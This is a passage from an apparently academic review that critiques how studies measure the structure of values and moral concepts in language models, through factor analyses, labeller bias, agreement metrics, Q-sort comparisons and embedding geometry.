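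The stability figure of 0.87 shows that a model's priorities among the five factors are stable across two sets of prompts. Ye and colleagues tested 17 of the models twice without any role, once on ordinary questions about values and once on the harmful requests in SALAD-Bench. They correlated each model's five factor scores between the two tests, then averaged the correlations. The correlation was 0.985 for Llama-2-7b but only 0.186 for an early version of Mistral 7B. Most models that put social responsibility first and risk-taking last on one set of prompts did much the same on the other. The figure doesn't show whether the factors themselves are stable, because Ye and colleagues didn't extract new factors from the second set of prompts to see whether the same five came out.

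A more direct test of the structure gave a weaker result. Ye and colleagues derived the factors from half of their data and checked how well they fitted the other half. On a common index of fit, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually hope for at least 0.9, the five factors scored 0.68. The same values scored 0.56 when sorted into Schwartz's four broad groups and 0.23 when sorted into his ten values. On another index, RMSEA, the five factors did slightly worse than either of Schwartz's groupings. The five factors may summarize the values better than Schwartz's categories do, but they leave much of the pattern unexplained.

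### What the methods assume

| Study | Source of the values | Two values are related if | Number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | A model's reading of real conversations | Their labels have similar meanings | Five, chosen in advance |
| Anthropic (2026) | A fixed list, marked present or absent | Claude expresses them in the same conversations | Four axes |
| Biedma and colleagues | Models' descriptions of themselves | Models name them together, and the words have similar meanings | Three, from the factor analysis |
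| Ye and colleagues | A model's reading of advice | They rise and fall together across models and roles | Five, from the factor analysis and reliability |

The same pair of values can be close by one of these criteria and opposed by another. Warmth and rigour might be close in a model's description of itself, since a good assistant claims both, but opposed in its conversations, where replies with more of one tend to have less of the other. Studies using different criteria would then get different results even if they all measured the same model perfectly.

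Anthropic's axes describe differences between conversations, while Ye and colleagues' factors describe differences between models or roles. A value that every model expresses equally often can't contribute to Ye and colleagues' factors, however much it varies between conversations. Neither result is the taxonomy of a single model, because the 2026 axes pool three models and the factors pool 33.

Ye and colleagues criticise ValueLex partly because its method fails to reproduce Schwartz's circle. They matched its words to Schwartz's ten values, computed how often the values occurred together in the models' lists, and found that most of the correlations contradicted the theory. This is a fault only if models arrange values as people do, which the studies set out to discover. Their complaint about coverage is stronger. By their similarity measure, the ValueLex vocabulary has no equivalent of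 achievement, self-direction or hedonism, all of which appeared when models gave advice.

In the ValueLex study, Biedma and colleagues counted 564 distinct words from pretrained models and 197 in their main sample, and concluded that pretrained models have more diverse values. But Ye and colleagues count 745 distinct values in the ValueLex material from fine-tuned models. The 197 words seem to be what remained after heavier filtering, so the difference between 564 and 197 may have little to do with the models.

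### Whether the labelling model imposes its own taxonomy

In most of these studies, one language model labels the values another has expressed. As with the labels for blackmail and coercion, the resulting structure could therefore reflect how the labelling model organises values rather than how the studied model does.

Accuracy checks don't rule this out, because a small number of errors can create a strong association if they all add the same label to the same kind of conversation. Suppose warmth and encouragement each occur in 100 of 1,000 conversations and are unrelated, so that 10 conversations have both. The labeller gets everything right except that it adds "encouragement" to a fifth of the 90 conversations that have only warmth. That is 18 errors, so its labels for encouragement are 98.2% accurate. But 28 conversations now have both labels, and the lift rises from 1 to about 2.4. A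 reviewer who checked 80 conversations would expect to see one or two of these errors and have no reason to think they mattered.

Human validation of single labels is nevertheless the check that the studies use most. The 98.8% in *Values in the Wild* is of this kind. So are the figures that Ye and colleagues cite for their tools: three annotators all approved 91% of the values that Kaleido generated, and ValueLlama matched psychologists' judgments about 90% of the time. *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Analysis of Values, Agendas, and Observations* (2024) reports that its own model extracted values about as well as human annotators did. Together these results make it unlikely that the labels are arbitrary. They leave open whether the errors are correlated. (Biedma and colleagues report an agreement of 0.8 between GPT-4 and human scorers, but this is for a later test in which models complete sentences,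 not for the construction of the taxonomy.)

A fixed vocabulary helps in a different way. It kept the 2026 study's labeller, which The Decoder identifies as Sonnet 4.6, from inventing categories and made it decide on each of the 339 values, though one decision could still influence the next. People built the vocabulary by merging labels that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written, so it can't include a value the model never named. The merging also involves a lot of discretion. In *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings*, a model that combined only highly similar labels reduced 3,302 values to 2,940, whereas Anthropic's researchers reduced 3,307 to 339.

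Anthropic's researchers also reviewed labels by hand and tested the labeller on 800 conversations translated into eight languages. They used the translations to check whether Sonnet 4.6 rated the same content as warmer in Hindi than in English. The Decoder reports that the company still can't rule out some bias of this kind. According to the report, the axes also match Anthropic's own descriptions of its models, so the match isn't an independent check.

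Huang and colleagues partly defend using Claude to label Claude's replies on the grounds that it may be better at recognising the principles behind them. This has some merit for recovering a taxonomy, because if the same model wrote and labelled the replies, an imposed taxonomy would at least be that model's own. It would still show how the model classifies values when reading, not how it uses them when writing. The defence is weaker when Sonnet 4.6 labels Opus 4.7's replies, and it fails when ValueLlama scores 33 models from different developers.

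The obvious way to test whether the axes come from the labeller is to have a model from another developer label the same conversations and then rebuild the structure. None of the four studies reports doing this. As a control, researchers could also run the procedure on replies written by people, or on replies from a model trained to keep warmth and encouragement apart. If the same axes appeared, they would most likely come from the labeller.

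## Measuring agreement between a model's structure and a human one

A researcher needs a numerical measure of agreement between two structures to tell whether a model arranges harms as people do, or whether a second labeller recovers the same axes as the first. Orderings, cluster trees and maps each need a different measure.

### Links in a "kind of" ordering

A researcher can compare a model's "kind of" ordering with a human one by counting the links they share. Precision (P) is the share of the model's links that appear in the human ordering, and recall (R) is the share of the human links that appear in the model's. F1 combines them as 2PR/(P + R).

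Suppose people put coercion and dishonesty under wrongdoing, blackmail and kidnapping under coercion, and fraud under dishonesty. These five direct links imply three more, because blackmail, kidnapping and fraud are also kinds of wrongdoing. *Who Should Go First?* (2021) counts implied links by connecting every concept to all its ancestors in both taxonomies before comparing them. Here are the scores of three invented models:

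| Model's ordering | F1, direct links only | Precision, all links | Recall, all links | F1, all links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above, but blackmail under dishonesty | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| As above, but blackmail directly under wrongdoing | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| All five concepts directly under wrongdoing | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.77 |

Counting only direct links is stricter, as *End-to-End Reinforcement Learning for Automatic Taxonomy Induction* (2018) points out, but it gives the first two models the same score, even though the first misclassifies blackmail and the second only fails to place it in a narrower category. Counting all links distinguishes these errors, but it also gives 0.77 to the third model, which has no intermediate categories. Leaving out links to the top concept fixes this by reducing the third model's recall to 0.

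Recall also requires a complete human ordering, which nobody has for values or harms. *HiExpan* (2019) builds its reference set of direct links by pooling the links that the competing methods produced, so a link that every method missed can't lower any method's recall. Published harm taxonomies also differ from one another, so a model can score badly against one and well against another.

### The odd one out in a tree

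Two cluster trees can be compared by which concepts they join first, since they have no "kind of" links to count. For any three concepts, a tree joins two before it adds the third, which is the odd one out. The agreement between two trees is the share of triples for which both have the same odd one out. Schwartz's 19 values form 969 triples. If a researcher shuffled the names on one tree at random, the two trees would still agree on a third of the triples on average.

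### Distances on a map

For maps, a common measure is representational similarity analysis, which neuroscientists use to compare brain activity with computational models. It ranks the distances between all pairs of items in each map and correlates the two rankings. These are invented distances for four values:

| Pair | Human distance | Rank | Model distance | Rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
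| Universalism–benevolence | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Security–power | 0.6 | 2 | 1.1 | 4 | 4 |
| Benevolence–security | 0.9 | 3 | 0.3 | 1 | 4 |
| Universalism–security | 1.2 | 4 | 0.7 | 3 | 1 |
| Benevolence–power | 1.3 | 5 | 1.3 | 5 | 0 |
| Universalism–power | 1.7 | 6 | 1.5 | 6 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 10. With six pairs, Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − (6 × 10) / (6 × (6² − 1)) = 1 − 60/210 = 0.71.

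Despite the high rank correlation, the same distances produce very different trees. The human tree pairs universalism with benevolence and security with power. The model's tree joins benevolence and security first, then adds universalism and finally power. The trees agree on only one of the four triples (universalism, benevolence and power), which is worse than chance. The rank correlation is high mostly because power is far from universalism and benevolence on both maps, whereas the trees depend on which values are closest.

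*A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) recommends correlating the ranks of the two sets of distances, because there is usually no reason to expect the distances themselves to be proportional. It warns against Spearman's correlation when one structure contains many ties, as a list of categories does if every pair within a category counts as equally close. In the paper's simulation, Spearman's correlation was higher for two such simplified structures than for the true one, while Kendall's tau-a, another rank correlation, was highest for the true one.

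Procrustes analysis compares positions instead of distances. A map has no natural "up" or "left", so the analysis shifts and rotates one map, flipping it if necessary, until matching points lie as close together as possible. Zheng and colleagues then correlate the aligned coordinates and call the result φ. *Teaching Values to Machines* (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, 2026) instead subtracts the remaining squared error from 1 to get a similarity score. If both maps have the same centre and size, this score is the square of φ, so a φ of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.81 describe the same fit.

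### Chance baselines and human ceilings

None of these scores means much without knowing what unrelated structures would get. The usual baseline comes from shuffling the names of the items on one map and computing the score again. *Computational mechanisms underlying cortical responses to the affordance properties of visual scenes*, a study of brain activity, does this 5,000 times and calculates

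p = (number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real names + 1) / (number of shuffles + 1).

Four values have only 24 possible orders. In the example above, the real order scores 0.71 and the next best, which swaps universalism and benevolence, scores 0.54. The chance of drawing the best order at random is 1/24, or about 0.04, and even a perfect match couldn't make it lower. Nili and colleagues say that such a test needs at least seven items, and their software requires 20.

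Procrustes scores especially need a baseline. Because the analysis picks the best rotation, even unrelated maps get a positive score. By a rough calculation, two random maps of 140 items in three dimensions would have an average φ of about 0.12. Random maps with fewer items score higher on average. On Yehudai and colleagues' scale, two random maps of ten values on a plane would average about 0.17.

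A model's score also has to be judged against a ceiling, because people don't agree perfectly with one another. Nili and colleagues estimate the ceiling's lower limit by correlating each person's map with the average of everyone else's, and its upper limit by including that person in the average. If people's maps correlate at 0.4 with the average of the others, a model that scores 0.35 agrees with the group about as well as most people do.

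For values, the ceiling on agreement may be fairly low. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports that different models' answers to a standard values questionnaire correlate at 0.85 to 1.0, while the correlations between people vary widely. Differences between human groups can also serve as a yardstick. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) placed 106 models and about 95,000 survey respondents in a space defined by Schwartz's ten values. The largest distance between two countries was 0.484, and most models were farther than that from every country. About 92% of the squared gap came from different average priorities, so this result mostly concerns what models value rather than how they group values.

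### The symmetric Q-sort study

Zheng and colleagues compared people and models directly by giving both the same task, a Q-sort. In a Q-sort, each column holds a fixed number of statements, so participants can't rate everything highly. Here they sorted 140 moral principles by how far each was "worth prioritizing". The nine columns ran from +4 to −4 and held 8, 12, 16, 20, 28, 20, 16, 12 and 8 statements.

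The 35 participants, recruited through the researchers' personal networks, lived in 22 countries, and 31 were under 35. The 12 models, three each from the GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families, ranked the statements from first to last. A fixed rule then put the top eight in the +4 column, the next 12 in the +3 column, and so on. Each model did the task ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at 0.7, for 240 sorts in all.

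To build the human map, Zheng and colleagues looked for groups of people with similar priorities. They found three factors, defined by 22, 8 and 5 people, and computed one idealised sort for each. A statement's coordinates are its columns in the three idealised sorts. For example, the principle that human rights should override group norms is at (1, 4, 4). Leaving out any one participant hardly changed the first two factors, but the third factor's correlation with the original fell as low as 0.75.

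The researchers named the factors Empathic Protection, Civic Decency, and Liberty & Accountability, but the names don't fit the statements well. The study labels liberty as a concern in six of the eight top statements for Civic Decency, but in only one of the eight for Liberty & Accountability. The low columns are also hard to interpret. The instructions describe −4 as "extremely unacceptable", but the quotas force people to put 56 statements in negative columns, even though most people would accept nearly all of the 140. In the first factor, the claim that unequal pay for the same work is unjust is at −4, which more likely indicates low priority than rejection.

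For each model at each temperature, Zheng and colleagues used principal component analysis to reduce the ten sorts to a three-dimensional map. They compared this with the human map using both φ and the rank correlation of distances, ρ:

| Family | Conditions with a score | φ | ρ | Correlation between repeated sorts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 6 of 6 | 0.156 to 0.372 | 0.009 to 0.142 | 0.473 to 0.751 |
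| DeepSeek | 6 of 6 | 0.123 to 0.371 | −0.040 to 0.176 | 0.599 to 0.863 |
| Qwen3 | 2 of 6 | 0.144 to 0.237 | 0.020 to 0.122 | 0.803 to 1.000 |
| Gemini | 5 of 6 | 0.042 to 0.124 | −0.033 to 0.063 | 0.759 to 1.000 |

These scores are low, and newer models didn't do consistently better. GPT-3.5-Turbo's φ was 0.277 at temperature 0 and 0.341 at 0.7, compared with 0.186 and 0.156 for GPT-5.2. Temperature had no consistent effect either. Using the models' full rankings instead of the nine columns gave similar results.

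The study reports no shuffled baseline and no measure of how well people agree with each other. If unrelated maps average about 0.12, all the Gemini scores are at or below chance, while the top scores, about 0.37, are well above it. Without a measure of human agreement, we can't tell whether those top scores are poor or close to the best possible.

### Collapsed conditions, regions and wording

Five of the 24 conditions have no score because the repeated sorts were too similar to support a three-dimensional map. These were Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B at both temperatures and Gemini-3-Flash-Preview at temperature 0. Zheng and colleagues rightly treat these scores as undefined rather than very high or very low. Identical rankings of 140 statements at temperature 0.7 are odd. The validity checks only confirm that each statement appears exactly once, so a model that copied out the list in its original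 order would pass them.

Zheng and colleagues also scored separate regions of the Schwartz circle and found that a model could match the human distances in one region while having weak or even negative correlations in another. An overall score can easily hide this. The 140 statements form 9,730 pairs, but only 28 of those pairs lie within the eight statements about self-enhancement, so a model could get the distances in that region completely wrong with almost no effect on ρ. The regional scores are also incomplete, because they leave out pairs that cross regions, such as power and universalism.

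The choice of statements also limits the regional results. Almost half of the statements (69) belong to one region between openness to change and self-transcendence. Only six of Schwartz's 19 values have the eight statements the researchers required for a separate score, and three have no statements.

GPT-5.1's priorities changed a great deal with the wording of the prompt. The study reports this check only for that model. The correlation between its average sorts under different wordings was 0.099 at temperature 0 and 0.302 at 0.7. Random variation between runs can't explain figures this low. At temperature 0, single runs with the same wording correlated at 0.484, so averages of three runs, the number used for each wording, should correlate at about 0.74. Despite this sensitivity to wording, GPT-5.1 matched the human map best, with the highest φ at both temperatures.

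### Differences between people and differences between runs

The human map reflects differences between people, while each model's map reflects differences between repeated runs of one model. The closest human equivalent of a model's map would come from one person doing the sort ten times. In psychology, Skimina, Cieciuch and Revelle (2021), in *Between‐ and within‐person structures of value traits and value states*, point out that most of the evidence for the circular structure of values comes from comparisons between people, and argue that researchers should treat structures within a person separately.

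Principal component analysis adds to the mismatch because it normally starts by subtracting each statement's average position, which leaves only the changes between runs. If a model always puts one statement first and another last, both end up at the same point on its map. On the human map, a statement that all three groups put at the top is at (4, 4, 4) and one that they all put at the bottom is at (−4, −4, −4), as far away as possible. A model with the same priorities as people but no randomness would have no map. With a little randomness, its map would mainly show which statements changed position between runs.

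The results fit this explanation. Across the nine models with a score at temperature 0, the rank correlation between φ and the consistency of repeated sorts is −0.75, so models that sorted less consistently tended to score as more human-like. At temperature 0.7, with ten models, the correlation is −0.67. The samples are small, and models from the same family aren't independent, but the pattern is a reason not to read φ as a measure of how human a model's values are.

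The results of *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values* show how much the source of variation matters. Its six models answered the questionnaire 300 times under each of several prompts, and the researchers compared the resulting maps of Schwartz's 19 values with one from 53,472 people:

| Prompt | Squared difference from the human map |
|---|---|
| Questionnaire only | 0.42 to 0.92 |
| Answer as someone with a given name | 0.12 to 0.71 |
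| Answer as someone of a given age, gender, job and hobby | 0.15 to 0.75 |
| Answer as someone who holds a given value | 0.10 to 0.23 |

If the maps have the usual unit size, random positions would give a difference of about 0.92, the same as GPT-4's result at temperature 0 with no role. When given a value to adopt, GPT-4 scored 0.23 at the same temperature.

Yehudai and colleagues got similarly good results by mixing answers from models that adopted different values. For seven models, the similarity to the human map was between 0.71 and 0.88, compared with 0.17 expected by chance. The mixture that did best on average used the human frequencies of dominant values. For the 53% of people who have no dominant value, it used answers the model gave without a role.

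These good scores, like Ye and colleagues' factors, are evidence of how a model arranges values when it plays a role. A model playing someone who loves power also rates neighbouring values high and opposite ones low, which is enough to produce the circle. Repeated runs without a role vary too little to be good evidence of how the model arranges values when it answers as itself.

Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, found the same problem with personality. They gave two questionnaires to 365 people and ran them about 400 times on each of three GPT models. The people's answers to the main questionnaire grouped roughly as the theory predicts, but those of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 did not. GPT-4-Turbo's answers couldn't be analysed this way because it answered some questions identically every time. Peereboom and colleagues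 had assumed that each run of a model is like a different person drawn from a population, but they note that a model might be more like one person, and no questionnaire can be validated on a single person. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) also cautions that such failures don't prove that models lack the traits, since the methods may be unsuitable.

Treating each model as one respondent would make the designs more alike, but the result would again describe a pool of models instead of a single one, and it might have little to do with values. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that a single dimension explained 47.1% of the variance in their scores. That dimension partly reflected how willing the models were to attribute experiences to themselves, and partly how socially desirable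 their answers were.

A better comparison would ask people and models the same direct question about structure, such as which of three principles is the odd one out. Each person and each model would then have its own map, even if their answers never varied, and the agreement between people would set the ceiling. To find out how high φ can go when the sorts come from people, Zheng and colleagues could draw ten participants at random from the existing data, build a map from their sorts exactly as they did for a model, and score it against the human map.

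### The fallback score

Zheng and colleagues also report a simpler score that doesn't depend on variation between runs. They average a model's ten sorts and take the highest correlation between that average and any of the three idealised human sorts. This score is available for all 24 conditions, including the collapsed ones, and it compares the model's average priorities with average human ones. But it only measures agreement on which statements rank high and doesn't measure how the statements relate to one another.

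The median is 0.143 and the maximum is 0.332. Taking the best of three correlations raises the score, so an unrelated sort would average about 0.07 and exceed 0.18 about one time in twenty. The median condition is therefore not clearly better than chance. The fallback score also correlates at −0.409 with φ, so models with more humanlike priorities tended to have less humanlike maps. Zheng and colleagues correctly conclude that φ captures something beyond average priorities, but the extra information could be about how a model's answers fluctuate.

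Correlations between the idealised sorts for the human factors give a rough benchmark for this score. They are about 0.35 for the first and third factors, about 0.11 for the first and second, and about zero for the second and third. The median model is thus about as close to its nearest human group as the second group is to the first. These correlations make people look more divided than they are, because the analysis picks factors that differ as much as possible, and two individual participants may well agree more.

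*Knowing But Not Doing* reports a correlation of 0.91 between the average questionnaire answers of people and models on Schwartz's ten values. The low fallback scores are compatible with this result, because people and models can both rank benevolence above power and still disagree about which of 18 statements on caring for others matters most.

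## Moral and value concepts in embeddings and activations

Maps of a model's internal vectors, unlike maps of repeated sorts, don't require its answers to vary, because a single pass over a text produces an activation that researchers can compare with others. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 used vectors this way, two for Schwartz's values and two for the moral foundations.

### From concept vectors to a tree

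Researchers first represent each concept by a vector, which can be an embedding of a text about the concept or a concept direction in a model's activations. They then compute the cosine of the angle between each pair of vectors,

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Finally, they cluster the concepts, which gives a tree, or project the vectors onto a plane, which gives a map.

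Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, applied this procedure to six moral foundations in OLMo-2 1B, a small open model. These are the cosines at layer 7, near the middle of the model:

| | Fairness | Liberty | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Fairness | | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
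| Liberty | | | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Loyalty | | | | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Authority | | | | | 0.30 |

The cosines differ so little that the clustering method affects the tree. The usual methods all join loyalty and authority first and then add liberty. Ward's method, which Reblitz-Richardson used, next joins care and fairness, a pair that Moral Foundations Theory predicts. Average linkage, which compares groups by the mean cosine between their members, would instead add fairness to the group of three, because fairness has a mean cosine of 0.27 with that group and a cosine of 0.26 with care. It would then add sanctity and finally care.

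The choice of neutral text has a larger effect. A concept direction depends on the texts without the concept as much as on those with it. Reblitz-Richardson also built directions for six non-moral concepts, including tense and sentiment. The mean cosine between the directions was 0.013 when each concept had its own closely matched neutral sentences. It rose to 0.53 when six non-moral concepts shared one pool of 40 neutral statements, because every direction then included whatever distinguished that pool from the concept texts.

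The directions also depend on the method used to find them. At the model's first layer, the six moral directions had a mean pairwise cosine of 0.22 when found with probes and 0.41 when found by subtracting averages. For the same foundation, the two methods' directions had a cosine of only about 0.7.

The direction computed for a moral foundation can change substantially with the source of the moral texts. In the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, Reblitz-Richardson computed directions from 30 published vignettes and from the study's own sentences, subtracting averages in both cases. Directions for the same foundation had cosines of 0.07 to 0.21 across the two sets, while directions for different foundations had a mean cosine of 0.41 within the study's own sentences. A direction such as "care" from the study's sentences was therefore typically closer to the other foundations in that set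 than to "care" from the vignettes. Sampling noise explains part of this, since there were only five vignettes per foundation, but a tree built from a single set of texts could reflect the texts more than the concepts.

Trees also vary by layer. Care and sanctity fell into the same cluster at 10 of the small model's 16 layers, but not at layer 7. Activations tend to get longer towards the end of a model, which inflates raw distances and can make comparisons between layers misleading. Cosines are unaffected because they don't depend on length.

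Researchers also have to reduce a text's many activations to one. Reblitz-Richardson averages over all the tokens in a sentence. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses only the last token, by which point the model has processed the whole text. An average gives early tokens equal weight, even though the model may not yet have reached the words that make the sentence about betrayal rather than friendship at that point.

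### Why the geometry follows a hierarchy

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, explain why vectors should reflect "kind of" relations at all. They score how often two words i and j appear near each other with

M = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j),

where P_ij is the probability of finding both words in a short stretch of text, and P_i and P_j are the probabilities of finding each one. The score is 0 if the words occur together as often as chance predicts, and it approaches 2 if they occur together far more often. On average, it falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between two nouns in WordNet. In one fitted curve, each extra step multiplies it by about 0.29.

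Suppose a taxonomy divides wrongdoing into coercion and dishonesty. Coercion divides into blackmail and kidnapping, and dishonesty divides into fraud and perjury. Blackmail is two steps from kidnapping and four from fraud, so on that curve its score with fraud would be about a twelfth of its score with kidnapping.

Word2vec, an early method for learning word vectors, in effect chooses vectors whose inner products approximate these scores. Nava and Wyart prove that, for a regular tree with two branches at each point, the main component of the vectors varies only with depth and the next separates the two largest branches, here coercion and dishonesty. Later components separate blackmail from kidnapping and fraud from perjury. Broad contrasts come first because more pairs of words contribute to them.

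To test the prediction, Nava and Wyart sampled trees of 15 words from WordNet. They compared the predicted components with those of word2vec vectors and of Gemma 2B's unembeddings, the vectors the model uses to score each possible next token. Both matched the prediction much better than when the words were shuffled. This held for trees under "cognition" as well as "organism", so the pattern isn't limited to physical things.

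The result revises an earlier explanation by Kiho Park and colleagues. They reasoned that changing a text's subject from birds to fish shouldn't change whether it is about animals, so the step from "animal" to "bird" should be perpendicular to the "animal" direction. In general, a narrower concept should equal its parent plus a perpendicular refinement. They tested this with the cosine between (child − parent) and the parent, which should be close to 0. Nava and Wyart found values near 0 in Gemma, but they also found them in vectors built only from the fitted co-occurrence curve, where the values weren't exactly 0 even without noise. Because word statistics are enough to produce nearly perpendicular directions, finding such directions in a model isn't evidence that it has a special mechanism for hierarchy.

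Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, reach a similar conclusion about the task on which language models train. They analyse a table of which words can follow which contexts. In a simplified model, the learned vectors reflect the table's main components, and training picks up the largest first. In their small example about organisms, the first component separates plants from animals and the second separates mammals from other animals. Combining the signs of the components defines nested categories, as in a concept lattice, where each added condition gives a narrower concept. One sign picks out animals, a second narrows the category to mammals, and a third to felines.

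This account has some difficulties with moral vocabulary. Like lift, the co-occurrence score is symmetric, so it can't show which of two related words is broader. The component that varies with depth could help, but it was nearly constant in the organism example. The curve is also an average, and individual pairs can depart from it. "Blackmail" may well appear near "photographs" more often than near "kidnapping", although kidnapping, unlike a photograph, is also a wrong. Opposites such as "honest" and "dishonest" tend to appear in the same discussions, which gives them similar vectors.

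### Opposed values in questionnaire items

The problem of opposites is most serious for Schwartz's values, because the circle depends on which values conflict. Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, tried to recover the circle from the wording of Schwartz's revised questionnaire, without asking a model to answer it. They used embedding models to turn its 57 items into vectors. Each of the 19 values has three items, and each item describes a person to whom something matters, such as having a good time.

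When people answer the questionnaire, their ratings of opposed values correlate negatively, but raw embeddings of the items rarely produce negative correlations. Pellert and colleagues attribute this to general features of language that all the items share, which raise the similarity between every pair. Their method, SQuID, subtracts the average of all 57 item embeddings from each one.

As a simplified example, suppose the embedding of a power item is (5, 1) and that of a universalism item is (5, −1), where the 5 reflects the format they share. Their cosine similarity is 0.92. Subtracting their average, (5, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine similarity is −1.

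After this step, the similarities between the 19 values correlated at 0.74 with those from people in 49 countries, explaining 55% of the variance. A two-dimensional map of the embeddings formed a rough circle, with the three kinds of universalism together and power roughly opposite them. After Procrustes alignment with the human map, the coordinates had cosines of 0.88 on one axis and 0.82 on the other, whereas randomly placed values would typically score about 0.3. Stimulation, however, lay closer to hedonism than it does in the human data.

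However, subtracting the average makes some concepts look opposed whether or not they conflict. The adjusted vectors add up to zero, so they can't all point the same way. If a questionnaire contained only items about benevolence and universalism, which are neighbours on Schwartz's circle of values, subtraction would make them look like opposites. Schwartz's items cover the whole circle, so their average is a sensible baseline. A list of harms has no natural boundary, and adding ten kinds of fraud would shift the average and could change which harms appear opposed.

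The result is also weak evidence about how a chat model uses values. Psychologists wrote the items to express the theory, so the wording may already contain much of the circle. Items about protecting nature, for example, are easy to group because they all mention nature. The questionnaire may also have been in the embedding models' training data, although Pellert and colleagues doubt that this affected the results much.

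### Values with and without instructions

In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied activations from a model's own answers. They collected 26,334 value-related opening messages from real chatbot conversations. Their models answered each message both without instructions about values and with an instruction to prioritise one of Schwartz's ten values. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer expressed the value. For each value, they calculated the difference in average activations between answers that expressed it and answers that didn't, once for the uninstructed answers and once for the instructed ones. They call the first vector intrinsic and the second prompted.

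They then split each pair of vectors into a shared axis and a difference axis. If the two vectors have equal length, the shared axis points along their sum and the difference axis along their difference.

In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the first two components of the ten shared axes explained 72.5% of the variance, compared with about 22% for ten unrelated directions. On the resulting plane, the values clustered into Schwartz's four broad groups. For these groups, Procrustes analysis gave a similarity of about 0.6 to 0.7 with the theoretical circle. If this compares one position per group, it is weak evidence, because four randomly placed points would average about 0.5. The match for all ten values is more convincing, as it was significantly better than for random arrangements.

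The difference axes did not form a circle. A likely reason is that prompting adds much the same component whichever value the prompt names, and a shared component can't show how the values are arranged. The differences between prompted and intrinsic vectors had a mean cosine of 0.476 across the ten values, and Han and colleagues link what these differences share to compliance with instructions.

These findings partly address the concern that, in role-playing studies, the instruction to adopt a value could itself produce the circle. The shared axes include a component that is present without any instruction, but they are also partly derived from the prompted vectors, so testing the intrinsic vectors alone would be a cleaner check.

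The labeller remains a concern because GPT-4o-mini may often mark the same uninstructed answers as expressing both benevolence and universalism. The two vectors would then come from overlapping sets of answers and be similar regardless of how the model represents the values. Researchers could test for this by rebuilding the vectors from answers that express only one value.

### The moral foundations as directions

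Reblitz-Richardson trained one probe for each moral foundation on a set of 240 sentence pairs, 40 per foundation. Every pair matches a moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the sentences from handwritten examples. In the 1B model, each probe classified at least 14 of 16 held-out sentences correctly at every layer.

The mean cosine between the six directions is 0.26. It would be near 1 if the model detected only "something moral" and near 0 if it treated the foundations as unrelated. If all the pairwise cosines were equal, 26% of each direction's squared length would lie along a common component and 74% would be specific to its foundation.

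Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the common component is specific to morality, at least relative to the non-moral concepts, whose mean cosine was 0.013. That comparison is lenient, because tense, sentiment and the other four share no obvious parent concept, whereas all six foundations are kinds of moral concern. Six emotions or six sports would be a fairer comparison. The common component could also reflect emotional charge, an explanation that Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges but didn't test.

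The order in which the directions changed during training fits the theory that models learn broad contrasts first. The mean cosine rose from 0.06 before training to 0.34 after 5,000 steps, then fell slowly to 0.29 by step 36,000. The model apparently learned what the foundations have in common first and then separated them somewhat, though the decline in cosine is small.

### Testing for individualizing and binding groups

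According to Moral Foundations Theory, individualizing foundations should be closer to one another than to binding ones. Reblitz-Richardson counts liberty as individualizing, which gives two groups of three. At layer 7, the mean cosine was almost the same within the groups (0.265) as between them (0.260).

To judge such a difference, the study compares it with the result for every other way of splitting the six foundations into two groups of three. There are 20 ways to choose three foundations, but this counts each split twice, since choosing care, fairness and liberty gives the same split as choosing loyalty, authority and sanctity. That leaves ten distinct splits. Even if the predicted split ranked first among the ten, the p-value would be 0.10, so the test could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05.

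The predicted split never ranked higher than fourth at any layer of the 1B model, so p was at least 0.40. This result doesn't support the two groups, but it doesn't rule out a weak tendency towards them. A study with eight narrower concepts, four from each group, would have 35 distinct splits, so its p-value could be as low as about 0.03.

The pairing of care with sanctity, which Reblitz-Richardson describes as the most consistent pattern, is also uncertain. The two foundations shared a cluster at only 10 of 16 layers (63%). If sharing a cluster means being on the same side of the tree's first division, two foundations chosen at random would share one 40% to 67% of the time, depending on the sizes of the groups. Neighbouring layers also tend to give similar results, so the 16 layers aren't independent tests. The pairing does make sense, because both foundations involve protection, of people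 in one case and of sacred things in the other.

### How far the two moral studies conflict

The first version of *Tracing Moral Foundations*, from January 2026, covered two models and concluded that both distinguish the moral foundations in a way that aligns with human judgments. A later version covers seven Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, each before and after training as an assistant, for a total of 14.

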